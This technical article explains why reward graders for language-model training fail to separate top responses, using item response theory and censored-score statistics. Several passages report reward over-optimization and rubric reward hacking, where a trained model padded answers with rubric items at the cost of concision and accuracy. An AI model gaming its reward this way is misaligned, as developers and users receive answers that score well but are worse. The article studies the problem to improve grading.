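# Measuring quality differences among top responses when training reward signals

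## Graders, rewards and the top of the scale

Developers train language models partly by scoring their responses. The model produces several responses to a prompt, a scoring program gives each one a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. As the model improves, more of its responses tend to score at or near the top of the scale, and the scores stop separating the best responses from the merely good ones. Exam designers call this a ceiling effect, a loss of measured differences that occurs when many true values lie at or above the top of the scale.

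Two answers to a medical question are checked against a list of ten yes-or-no requirements. Both name the right diagnosis, call it an emergency and recommend the right drug, and both meet all ten requirements. A physician would still prefer the first because it specifies the scan that would confirm the diagnosis. The list doesn't include a scan, so both answers get the same score and the same reward in training.

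Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a real example in *Chasing the Tail*. Their prompt describes a girl with pain at the inner corner of the eye, violent chills and double vision. Two answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both identify a clot in the cavernous sinus, a large vein behind the eyes. Both score 18 out of 20, losing two points for lacking a medical disclaimer. Another model, GPT-4.1, then revised the list of grading criteria. One of the additions was a requirement for urgent imaging, which only one answer met, and the new scores were 25 and 22 out of 27. The higher-scoring answer is not clearly better, however. Only the lower-scoring one explains how the infection could have spread from the tear duct to the sinus, and a list that rewarded that explanation might have reversed the order. Zhang and colleagues report no physician's verdict on the pair.

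Evaluating scores near the top of the scale means checking whether they separate the responses at all, and whether the higher-scoring responses are better.

### Three kinds of grader

A *grader* is anything that scores a response for training. *Quality*, written θ, is the unobserved property the grader is meant to measure. Three kinds of grader are common.

A *reward model* is a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard recipe. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick one, and developers fit the model so that the gap between the two scores predicts the choice:

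$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

A lead of one point means a 73% chance that a person picks the higher-scoring response, and a lead of three points means 95%. Only differences between scores matter here, so the scale has no natural zero and no maximum.

An *AI judge* is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026), for instance, uses the open-weight model Qwen3-14B, which reads the prompt, the response and a reference answer and gives a mark from 1 to 10. The mark is then rescaled to between 0 and 1. This scale has a maximum and few steps below it.

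A *rubric* is a list of explicit criteria for a good response, usually written for one prompt, which an AI judge then applies. Each *criterion* is a yes-or-no requirement, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response satisfies:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{k} w_k\, s_k(x,y)}{\sum_{k} w_k}$$

Here x is the prompt, y the response, w the weight of criterion k, and s is 1 if the response satisfies the criterion and 0 if not. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those about avoiding common mistakes 0.9. With three essential criteria, two important ones and one optional, a response that misses only the optional one scores 4.4/4.7, or about 0.94. All responses that satisfy every criterion score 1, even if some are better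 than others. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, models trained that way did up to 31% better, in relative terms, than models trained on a judge's mark without a rubric. Such gains explain the method's popularity. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) catalogues dozens of variants, some of which revise the criteria during training.

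The more common practice is to keep the grader fixed while the model in training changes at every step. *Judging the Judges* (2026) notes that work on rubric rewards has consistently treated the judge as a fixed implementation detail, usually a single model.

### From scores to updates

The model in training is called the *policy*. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind most of the rubric studies cited here, the policy writes a *rollout group*, a set of responses to one prompt, often 8 or 16 of them. The grader scores each response, and the algorithm converts the scores into *advantages*:

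$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\mathrm{SD}}$$

Here r_i is the score of response i, r̄ is the group's mean score, and SD is the standard deviation of the group's scores.

Training makes a response with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

If four responses score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, the mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation is about 0.087, so the first three each get an advantage of +0.58 and the last gets −1.73. The policy learns to avoid the last response but not which of the first three is best, even if one is far better than the others. If all four score 0.9, every score equals the mean and the group gives no learning signal, a condition known as *advantage collapse*. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the overall scale of the score differences. Scores of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.88 therefore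 produce exactly the same advantages as the first set, so a difference of 0.02 pushes the policy as hard as a difference of 0.2.

*Best-of-n sampling* involves no training. The model writes n responses, the grader scores them, and the highest-scoring one is kept. If ten of sixteen responses share the top score, the choice among those ten is arbitrary.

Both methods move the output away from what the starting model would have written. The usual yardstick for that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between the new probability of a response and its old one. For best-of-n it is at most log n − (n−1)/n, which comes to about 1.8 for n = 16 and about 6 for n = 1,000. In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward, so that the policy maximizes

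$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where π is the policy, π₀ the starting model and β the strength of the *KL penalty*. The purpose, as Liu and colleagues explain, is to stop the policy from drifting into regions where it exploits the grader's weaknesses.

This objective has an exact solution, and the solution makes plain what a tie costs. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β). With β at 0.1, a response that satisfies one more criterion out of ten equally weighted ones sees its odds against a rival rise by a factor of e, about 2.7. Two responses with equal scores keep exactly the odds they had before training began. If the starting model wrote the worse of the two medical answers three times as often as the better one, the optimal policy still does. (GRPO only approximates this solution, since it rescales rewards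 group by group, but it too gives equal scores equal advantages.)

The penalty's importance varies in practice. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) sets β to 0.1. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues used 0.001, on a different reward scale, and suspected that they could have omitted the penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains on mathematics with a rule-based checker, drops it.

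### Proxy reward and true reward

The *proxy reward* is the score the grader gives. The *true reward* is the quality that score stands for, which is never observed during training. The distinction matters once *over-optimization* begins, when further training keeps raising the proxy reward while the true reward falls.

In the classic measurement, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimized against the smaller ones. The gold score rose at first and later declined, under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. A KL penalty acted like early stopping, halting the policy sooner on the same curve without leading to a better one, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

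*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) ties how far one can safely optimize against a reward model to the amount of data used to train it. In the paper's model, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of human comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed between the policy and the starting model. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M draws from a bell curve exceeds the average by an amount that grows only as about √log M. Once K passes log M, moving further from the starting model adds no gain. More data helps, but doubling the gain means quadrupling log M, so leaving constants aside, ten thousand comparisons would have to become ten quadrillion. The derivation assumes that the quality of responses is independent and normally distributed, which may not hold for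 real responses, but the formula closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model (R² of 97% to 99%).

Scores rise and fall in the same way when the reward comes from rubrics. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded the policy's answers to a separate set of hard HealthBench prompts. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while GPT-4o mini's score for the same answers kept rising, to 72%. By then the policy was earning 98% of the available reward on the training rubrics, which left almost no room for a better answer to score higher. The stronger judge is itself a model and could be too harsh, but constant harshness would lower the whole curve without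 creating a peak. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that errors that change with the policy's style could create one, but they cite the late policy's template-like answers as evidence against that explanation.

### Why the top is the weak spot

Training moves responses toward the top of the scale, and the top is where a fixed grader has had the least preparation.

Reward models have trouble scoring top responses because of their training data. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), the comparisons come from the initial model's outputs, which mostly deserve low scores, so the reward model is trained on few responses that deserve high ones. To test the effect, Bai and colleagues split their comparison data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against one while scoring it with the other. The two models agreed early in training but later diverged, with the model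 not used to train the policy giving lower scores. They attributed this to a lack of data at the high end of the scale. The test may understate the problem, since two reward models trained on halves of one dataset can share the same mistakes.

With rubrics, the cause is how people or models write the criteria. Zhang and colleagues' instructions to GPT-4.1 include a rule of thumb that the current model should fail about half of the criteria, which is sensible when the rubric is first written. In item response theory, the statistics behind standardized tests, this amounts to setting the typical criterion's *difficulty*, the quality at which a response has an even chance of satisfying it, near the current model's level. But as the model improves, more criteria become *saturated*, meaning that every current response satisfies them, and each saturated criterion adds the same constant to every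 score.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often their initial rubrics matched the preferences of GPT-4.1, which they used as a stand-in for true preference. The rubrics matched on 66.2% of response pairs from a weak base model and 40.3% of pairs from a stronger model. The second figure is below the 50% expected from random guessing, but they counted ties as errors, so the errors include both pairs that the rubrics ordered wrongly and pairs that they did not order at all.

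### No ranking and wrong ranking

A grader can put responses in the wrong order or score them too close together, and these failures affect training differently. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates them with two quantities. *Accuracy* is the share of response pairs that the grader ranks in the same order as the true reward. *Reward variance* is the spread of the grader's scores over the responses that the policy is likely to write. A grader can do well on one and badly on the other, because accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores and variance doesn't depend on whether the order is right.

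Low reward variance slows training. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum time tenfold. This holds even for a grader that orders every pair correctly, and a less accurate grader with wider gaps between its scores can produce a better model in the same time. When all responses get the same score, the variance is zero and the reward does not push the model in any direction.

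Inaccurate rewards waste training time and also push the policy in the wrong direction. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a medical training run in which a strong AI judge checked the criteria, so careless checking could explain little of the result. A panel of three leading models then compared the trained model's answers with those of the model it started from. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but the same class of judges preferred the starting model on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. The trained model had learned to include what the rubric listed at the expense of qualities it left out, such as concision and factual precision. Judges without a rubric can also be wrong, but it is hard to call a reward sound when removing the rubric reverses the verdict.

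Fixing the first failure can cause the second. If the two answers about the girl's eye form a rollout group of their own, they tie under the original rubric and both get an advantage of zero. Under the revised rubric they score 0.93 and 0.81, which GRPO converts to advantages of +1 and −1. If the added criteria had been badly chosen and the worse answer had scored higher, the advantages would be just as large, but the worse answer would get the +1.

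## How item response theory shows where a grader is precise

The urgent-imaging requirement separated the two answers about the girl's eye because only one of them met it. Whether a criterion can separate two responses depends on how difficult the criterion is relative to the quality of the responses. Item response theory (IRT) quantifies this relationship.

*Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) reviews the field and lists the international school surveys PISA and TIMSS among its users. Classical test theory, the older approach, uses a test-taker's total score and usually assigns the same error to everyone's total. Item response theory (IRT) instead uses the properties of individual items to determine a separate error for each level of ability. An exam can be precise for average students and nearly useless for the best ones, and examiners who know the properties of its items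 can work this out before the best students take it.

### Difficulty and discrimination

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest model in 1960. A test-taker's ability θ and an item's difficulty b lie on the same scale, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them:

$$P = \sigma(\theta - b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

The logistic function σ traces an S-shaped curve, which passes through 50% where ability equals difficulty and approaches 100% far above it.

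Under Rasch's model every item's curve is equally steep. Allan Birnbaum dropped that restriction in 1968 with the two-parameter model, which adds a discrimination a for each item:

$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

With a = 0.5, a test-taker who moves from half a unit below b to half a unit above it goes from a 44% chance of success to 56%. With a = 3, the same move takes the chance from 18% to 82%. In a medical rubric, "gives sensible advice" would probably have a low a, because judges can read it in many ways, and "recommends urgent imaging" a high one. (Chen and colleagues trace the family back further, to models that Lawley published in 1943 and 1944 with the cumulative bell curve in place of σ. After rescaling, the two curves almost coincide.)

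### Responses as test-takers

Most researchers who apply IRT to language models treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark question as an item. For grading, each response has to be the test-taker instead. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) takes this approach to ranking documents, with rubric criteria as the items. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) applies it to training, giving each response in a rollout group its own quality θ and each criterion its own a and b.

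*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the scale has no natural origin or unit, so analysts have to fix both by convention. A convenient choice is to let the starting model's responses to a prompt average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If their quality follows a bell curve, about 2% of them lie above θ = 2 and about 0.1% above θ = 3. These high scores matter because both selection and training can move responses toward them. If a perfect grader picked the best of 16 responses, its pick would average about 1.8, and the best of 1,000 would average about 3.2. Training can move the whole distribution upward. The scale is also specific to one prompt and its rubric, so a 2 on one prompt need not mean the same as a 2 on another.

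The model rests on two assumptions. One is that a single quality θ governs all the criteria, so that a better response has a better chance on every one of them. The other is *local independence*: among responses of equal quality, satisfying one criterion makes satisfying another neither more nor less likely. The probability of a whole pattern of verdicts is then a product, where s is 1 for a satisfied criterion and 0 for a missed one:

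$$P(s_1,\dots,s_K \mid \theta) = \prod_{k} P_k^{\,s_k}(1-P_k)^{1-s_k}$$

Neither assumption holds exactly. The two answers about the girl's eye are hard to fit to the first, that quality is one-dimensional, because one was better on imaging and the other was better at explaining how the infection spread. A single number can't rank both ahead. The second, local independence, fails when two criteria restate each other. Yazdani and colleagues measured how much each verdict helped to predict the others, and found that fitted quality explained 73% to 85% of that dependence. Most of the remaining dependence was among criteria with similar wording. One-dimensional quality therefore seems a usable approximation for their rubrics, although rubrics with many near-duplicate criteria measure less than their length suggests.

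Even a good fit would not prove that θ measures quality. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, describes a coding benchmark whose questions have leaked into training data. The answers can fit an IRT model perfectly even though the shared trait behind them is memorization. Similarly, if a rubric's criteria all reward thoroughness, θ could measure thoroughness instead of quality. Below, "precision" therefore means precision about whatever the criteria have in common.

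### Information and standard error

A verdict that everyone could have predicted reveals nothing. If a response is so good that it satisfies a criterion 99.9% of the time, seeing it pass once more barely changes anyone's estimate of its quality. *Fisher information*, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, makes this exact. It compares how fast the chance of passing changes with quality to how noisy a single verdict is:

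$$I_k(\theta) = \frac{(\text{slope of } P_k)^2}{\text{variance of the verdict}} = \frac{\big[a_k P_k(1-P_k)\big]^2}{P_k(1-P_k)} = a_k^2\,P_k(1-P_k)$$

The product P(1 − P) reaches its maximum of 0.25 when P is one half, at θ = b. A criterion is therefore most informative about responses whose quality matches its difficulty. Far above b, the information falls by a factor of about e^a for each additional unit of quality, or about 4.5 when a = 1.5.

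High discrimination makes this loss worse. At its own difficulty, a criterion with a = 3 gives an information of 2.25, nine times as much as one with a = 1. Two units above that difficulty, the criterion with a = 3 gives only 0.022, while the one with a = 1 gives 0.105, because nearly every response at that level satisfies the first criterion and some still miss the second. If a rubric writer makes criteria more discriminating without making them harder, the grader becomes more precise near their difficulty but less precise among the top responses.

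Under local independence the information from separate criteria simply adds up, and the standard error of the quality estimate follows from the total:

$$I(\theta) = \sum_k a_k^2\,P_k(1-P_k), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{I(\theta)}}$$

Strictly, the inverse of the information is a lower bound on the variance of the estimate. *Learning meets Assessment* (2018) uses this bound to explain why adaptive exams choose the next question by its information. For a rubric of ten criteria, the standard error is only a rough guide. A very large value means that the verdicts hardly constrain θ, but it does not give the exact size of the errors to expect.

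The rubric's own total may not use all the information in the verdicts. Yazdani and colleagues prove that, for small changes in quality, no single score computed from the verdicts can have a signal-to-noise ratio higher than I(θ). With logistic curves, a weighted total reaches that limit only if the weights are proportional to the discriminations. If all discriminations are equal, as in Rasch's model, a plain count of satisfied criteria reaches it.

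Rubric writers usually set weights by importance, as Gunjal and colleagues did with 1.0 for essential criteria and 0.3 for optional ones. If five criteria have each of those weights and all ten are equally difficult and discriminating, the weighted total loses 22% of the available information. That loss may be acceptable, since a physician may want an emergency warning to count for more than a tidy summary even if the warning reveals little about the rest of the answer. But a single weight can't represent both how important a criterion is and how much evidence it provides.

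### A rubric with ten criteria

For example, a rubric might have ten equally weighted criteria with a = 1.5, five with difficulty −1 and five with difficulty 0. The typical response from the starting model then satisfies six or seven of them. The formulas above give the following values.

| Quality θ | Expected score out of 10 | Information | Standard error | Chance of a perfect score | Chance that all eight in a group are perfect |
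|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | 4.49 | 0.47 | 1% | about 0% |
| 1 | 8.9 | 2.19 | 0.68 | 29% | below 0.01% |
| 2 | 9.7 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 74% | 9% |
| 3 | 9.9 | 0.15 | 2.58 | 93% | 58% |

At θ = 2, for instance, each harder criterion has a(θ − b) = 3 and P = 0.953, so it contributes 2.25 × 0.953 × 0.047 = 0.102 to the total information. Each easier criterion has P = 0.989 and contributes 0.024. With five of each, the total is 0.63.

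Improving a response from θ = 0 to θ = 1 raises its score by about 2.3 points on average. Improving it from θ = 2 to θ = 3 adds only about 0.2 points on average, and since a response can only gain whole points, its score usually doesn't change. The last column assumes that all eight responses have equal quality, so it doesn't show how often the grader misses a real difference. If four responses are at θ = 2 and four are at θ = 3, all eight still get perfect scores 23% of the time. The group then gives no learning signal, even though half the responses are clearly better than the other half.

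The ceiling turns many correct rankings into ties but leaves the number of wrong ones almost unchanged. When one response is at θ = 1 and the other is at θ = 0, the better one scores higher 85% of the time, they tie 10% of the time, and the worse one scores higher about 5% of the time. When the responses are at θ = 3 and θ = 2, the better one scores higher only 24% of the time, they tie 71% of the time, and the worse one still scores higher about 5% of the time.

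But training uses only pairs that don't tie. Among those, the share in the wrong order rises from 6% to 17% for top responses, so the little signal that remains is also less reliable.

Adding more criteria of the same kind would be a poor remedy, because the rubric would need about 300 of them to measure responses at θ = 3 as precisely as the original ten measure those at θ = 0. If the five harder criteria all restated a single requirement, this redundancy would reduce the information at θ = 2 from 0.63 to about 0.22. Criteria with a difficulty of 2 or 3 would improve precision far more than adding easier ones, because their information peaks at the quality levels of the top responses.

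Real tests also give less information about the strongest test-takers. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) fitted an IRT model to 12 language models' answers to 29,309 benchmark questions. It found that 44% of the questions gave almost no information about a model of median ability, and 88% gave almost none about the strongest model. These shares treat every fitted difficulty as exact. Averaging over the uncertainty in the difficulties lowers the second figure to 6.5%, but this is limited reassurance. With only 12 models to calibrate the questions, many difficulties are so uncertain that the questions might be hard enough to be informative about the strongest model. In the same analysis, only 2 of the 66 pairs of models differed in ability with more than 95% confidence.

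Those are benchmark questions, and rubric criteria could behave differently. Yazdani and colleagues report that 52% to 81% of criteria, depending on the dataset and policy, received the same verdict for every response in a rollout group. These include criteria that every response failed, so the figure doesn't measure saturation alone.

### Scales from 1 to 10

An AI judge that gives marks from 1 to 10 needs a model with more than two outcomes. Fumiko Samejima published one in 1969, the *graded response model*, and Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, write it out for AI judges before fitting it to several of them. Each mark k above the lowest has a threshold β, the quality at which a mark of k or higher becomes an even chance:

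$$P(Y \ge k \mid \theta) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - \beta_k)\big)$$

A ten-point scale has nine thresholds in increasing order. A scale with two marks has one, and the model becomes Birnbaum's.

A mark on a ten-step scale gives only modestly more information than a yes-or-no criterion with the same discrimination a. However closely the thresholds are packed, the information from one mark can't exceed a²/3, compared with a²/4 for a yes-or-no criterion at its best. With a = 1.5 that is at most 0.75, against 4.49 for the ten-criterion rubric at θ = 0. A judge that weighs the whole answer before giving its mark might well have a higher discrimination than a single criterion does, and with a of about 3.7 one mark would match the whole rubric. Whether a given judge reaches that has to be measured.

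Above the highest threshold the advantage of the finer scale disappears. Let q be the chance that a response gets anything less than a 10. With many closely packed thresholds below the top one, the information from the mark is

$$I = a^2\left(q - q^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}q^3\right)$$

The part a²(q − q²) is the information that a single yes-or-no question, whether the response deserves a 10, would give by itself. The last term comes from all the lower thresholds together. It adds 17% at the top threshold, where q is one half, and less than 0.1% where a response gets a 10 in 95% of cases.

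If the nine thresholds run from −3 to 1 in half-unit steps, with a = 1.5, the information is 0.74 in the middle of that range and 0.10 at θ = 3. Useful measurement ends shortly above the highest threshold, and a scale from 1 to 100 would end there too if its top mark were equally easy to earn. The highest threshold depends on how the judge grades, not on the number at the top of the scale, and it is low for a lenient judge that gives a 10 to any competent answer. The judge's grading also determines how many thresholds are usable. Choi and colleagues point out that a judge that only ever gives 3, 4 or 5 on a five-point scale has two usable thresholds instead of four.

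Reward models have no maximum score, but the comparisons used to train them have a similar limit. As Stanford AIMS Lab shows, the chance that a person prefers one response to another is given by Rasch's formula, with the other response's quality in place of the item's difficulty. The information in a comparison is then P(1 − P), which is largest when the two responses are equally good. Comparing a response at θ = 3 with one at θ = 0 gives 0.045, while comparing it with an equal gives 0.25. Even when an excellent response appears in a reward model's training data, comparing it with mediocre ones therefore gives little information about how good it is.

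### Good responses that fail anyway

So far a sufficiently good response has been certain to pass. In practice judges overlook things. The *four-parameter model*, which Barton and Lord (1981), in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*, introduced, allows for this with an upper limit d:

$$P = c + (d - c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

The lower limit c comes from Birnbaum's three-parameter model and represents lucky guesses, such as the 25% a student can expect by guessing on a question with four options. In a rubric, c would represent bad responses that a lenient judge passes. *Microstate Response Model* (2026) describes how the models nest. Setting d = 1 and c = 0 gives the two-parameter model, and also setting a = 1 gives Rasch's model.

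In exams, psychometricians attribute a d below 1 to carelessness or inattention, which can make even a brilliant student miss an easy question. In grading, the judge can make the mistake instead. With d = 0.98, an answer far better than the criterion requires still fails it 2% of the time, perhaps because the judge missed the relevant sentence or mistook an unusual phrasing for an omission.

Two percent seems harmless, and for average responses it is. With c = 0 the information formula that Mandujano Reyes gives reduces to

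$$I = a^2\,\frac{P\,(d-P)^2}{d^2\,(1-P)}$$

For a criterion with a = 1.5 and b = 0, an upper limit of d = 0.98 reduces the information by 4% at θ = 0, about 30% at θ = 2 and 65% at θ = 3. The loss grows because almost every response near the top passes, so most of the evidence comes from the rare failures. At θ = 3, a response would fail this criterion on its merits 1.1% of the time. With the judge's mistakes added, it fails 3.1% of the time, and nearly two thirds of those failures are mistakes. If all ten criteria in the earlier rubric have d = 0.98, the standard error rises from 1.26 to 1.58 at θ = 2 and from 2.58 to 4.67 at θ = 3.

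Barton and Lord themselves found little use for the extra parameter, d. It improved the fit on only two of four sets of exam data, and it hardly changed the students' estimated abilities. That is a fair reason to leave d out when modeling an ordinary exam, where most students are in the range where it barely matters. It is a weaker reason to leave d out for a grader when training constantly pushes the test-takers toward the top.

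The figure of 0.98 assumes a 2% rate of wrongful failures, which is plausible for a strong judge but is not a measured value. Yazdani and colleagues had their judge, GPT-5.5, check each criterion three times, and on average 1.27% of the verdicts disagreed with the majority. This disagreement rate includes both wrongful passes and wrongful failures, and it leaves out mistakes the judge makes consistently.

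Judge mistakes of this kind also hide the ceiling effect. Suppose eight responses are so good that they lose points only when the judge makes a mistake, and that those mistakes are independent. Each response gets a perfect score with probability 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, so all eight get one only 20% of the time. In the other groups the scores differ, so advantage collapse doesn't occur and training appears to have a signal. If exactly one response loses a point, GRPO gives it an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven +0.38 each, and the policy learns to avoid an answer that was as good as the rest.

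## What a ceiling does to test scores, and what statistics can recover

Scores also pile up at the maximum in school exams, memory tests and patient questionnaires, and statisticians have a correction for it. The correction can estimate the average quality of a set of responses even when many of them have full marks. But it can't identify the better of two responses with full marks, which training requires.

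### Censored scores

A score is *censored* when the true value lies above the limit of the scale and the scale records the limit instead. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, write this as

$$y = \begin{cases} y^{*} & \text{if } y^{*} < b \\ b & \text{if } y^{*} \ge b \end{cases}$$

where y* is the true score, y the recorded score and b the ceiling. They distinguish censoring from cases where the maximum is the true value. If a program checks only whether a sum is right, every correct answer deserves the maximum and the score loses nothing. Perfect scores on a medical rubric are different, because answers that satisfy every criterion can still vary in quality.

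Censoring lowers both the average and the spread of scores. Suppose true scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the top 20% hit a ceiling at 0.84. The recorded mean is −0.11 and the recorded variance is 0.69. Censoring also shrinks differences between sets of responses. If the true scores in a second set are all 0.5 higher, 37% of them hit the ceiling, and the recorded averages differ by only 0.36.

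Wang and Li simulated the effect of a ceiling on paired comparisons, such as the same people's scores before and after a course. They drew pairs of true scores with a correlation of 0.5, applied the same ceiling to both, and ran a paired t-test, repeating each setting 1,000 times. In some runs, the second true scores averaged half a standard deviation higher than the first. In others, the averages were equal, but the second scores had a standard deviation 1.5 times as large. A sound test should give a significant result in about 5% of the runs with equal averages.

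| First scores at the ceiling | Understatement of a true improvement (50 pairs) | False differences with unequal spread (50 pairs) | False differences with unequal spread (500 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 5.8% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 14% | 9.7% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 28% | 17.5% | 91.9% |
| 30% | 38% | 23.4% | 99.2% |

The runs with a true improvement have more censoring than the first column shows. Their second scores are higher, so 22%, 37% and 49% of those scores are at the ceiling in the last three rows.

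The false differences arise because a ceiling lowers the average of a widely spread set of scores more than that of a narrow one. With 10% of the first scores at the ceiling, the cap lowers their average by about 0.05 and that of the more variable second scores by 0.16, so the second set appears worse. A larger sample shrinks the margin of error but doesn't remove this bias. For the same reason, a capped reward favors consistency. If two policies have the same average quality, the one whose responses vary more gets the lower average reward, because quality above the ceiling adds nothing to the reward.

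### Averages over many scores

Averages can still be informative despite heavy censoring. The best evidence comes from research on teachers' *value-added*, the part of students' progress that a statistical model attributes to their teacher. The model predicts each student's score from their background and last year's score, and a teacher whose students score higher than predicted has high value-added.

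Koedel and Betts (2009), in *Value-Added to What?*, used the mathematics scores of 30,354 fourth-graders taught by 596 teachers in San Diego. The test had no visible ceiling, and only 0.04% of students got the maximum score. They then created artificial ceilings by picking a percentile of the fourth-grade scores and lowering every score above it to the score at that percentile. This let them compare each teacher's value-added with and without a ceiling for the same test and students.

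With the ceiling at the 75th percentile, so that a quarter of fourth-graders had the maximum score, the new estimates correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with the originals, depending on the model. With the ceiling at the median, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.85. At the 33rd percentile, where two thirds of students had the maximum, it fell to between 0.72 and 0.77. Koedel and Betts chose this ceiling to resemble a Texas minimum-competency test. Under it, only 49% to 56% of the teachers originally in the top fifth stayed there, and 16% to 26% fell out of the top two fifths.

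This robustness would not extend to rankings of individual students. Each teacher's estimate averages over about 50 students, and most classes were mixed, so even a teacher of strong students usually had some below the ceiling. With the ceiling at the 75th percentile, teacher rankings barely changed, but all students in the top quarter tied. A developer who compares two policies' average scores over thousands of prompts is doing something like ranking teachers, but an algorithm that compares eight responses to one prompt has to rank individual responses, and any at the ceiling will tie.

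Studies disagree somewhat about which way a ceiling moves value-added estimates. Coe (2025) studied a reading test taken by 1,254 English pupils and simulated a test with similarly skewed scores. If the highest- and lowest-attaining classes had learned equally much, the highest classes' progress in raw marks would have appeared only 64% as large as the lowest classes'. This suggests teachers of strong students look worse than they are. But Resch and Isenberg (2018), in *How do Test Scores at the Ceiling Affect Value-Added Estimates?*, simulated a low ceiling and found that it moved value-added estimates toward the middle of the ranking rather than the bottom.

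The likely explanation is that Coe's figure compares raw gains, while a value-added model compares students who had similar scores the year before. If all of those students gained little because they were already near the maximum, a small gain counts as normal. This comparison probably doesn't fully correct for the ceiling, since Koedel and Betts found that their most severe ceiling lowered the rankings of teachers at advantaged schools.

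GRPO also compares responses to the same prompt, so a ceiling usually ties the best response with others at the maximum score rather than giving it a negative advantage.

### Correcting an average

The standard correction is the *Tobit model*, named after the economist James Tobin. It assumes that the true scores follow a bell curve, with an unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ, and looks for the values that make the recorded scores most probable. A score below the ceiling enters the calculation as an exact value. A score at the ceiling enters only as the statement that the true value is at least b:

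$$L(\mu,\sigma) = \prod_{y_i<b} \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{y_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\;\prod_{y_i=b}\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{b-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area to its left.

For example, suppose that 30% of responses score the maximum of 10 and 16% score below 7. On a bell curve, the top 30% starts 0.52 standard deviations above the mean, and the bottom 16% ends 0.99 below it. The three points between 7 and 10 therefore span 1.52 standard deviations, which makes σ about 2.0 and μ about 9.0. The plain average of the recorded scores would be 8.6. (A real Tobit fit uses all the scores instead of two percentages, but the principle is the same.)

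In Wang and Li's simulations of paired scores, the correction removed nearly all of the error. When scores truly improved, the usual version of the Tobit model was off by less than 3% on average. When they didn't, it reported a false difference about 5% of the time, which is the expected rate. Wang and Li also applied the model to 96 young adults who tried to recall a list of 12 words on two occasions. A third of them recalled all 12 words the first time, and 42% did the second time. The ordinary analysis estimated an improvement of 0.18 words, and the Tobit model estimated 0.38. The choice of method roughly doubled the estimate, but the example can't show which estimate is right because the true improvement is unknown.

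Koedel and Betts tested the correction on real scores whose uncensored values they knew. They estimated the effects of 116 schools instead of individual teachers and capped only the current year's scores. Under the most severe ceiling, the Tobit model raised the correlation with the uncensored estimates from 0.78 to 0.90. At least part of the remaining gap reflects information that the ceiling had removed.

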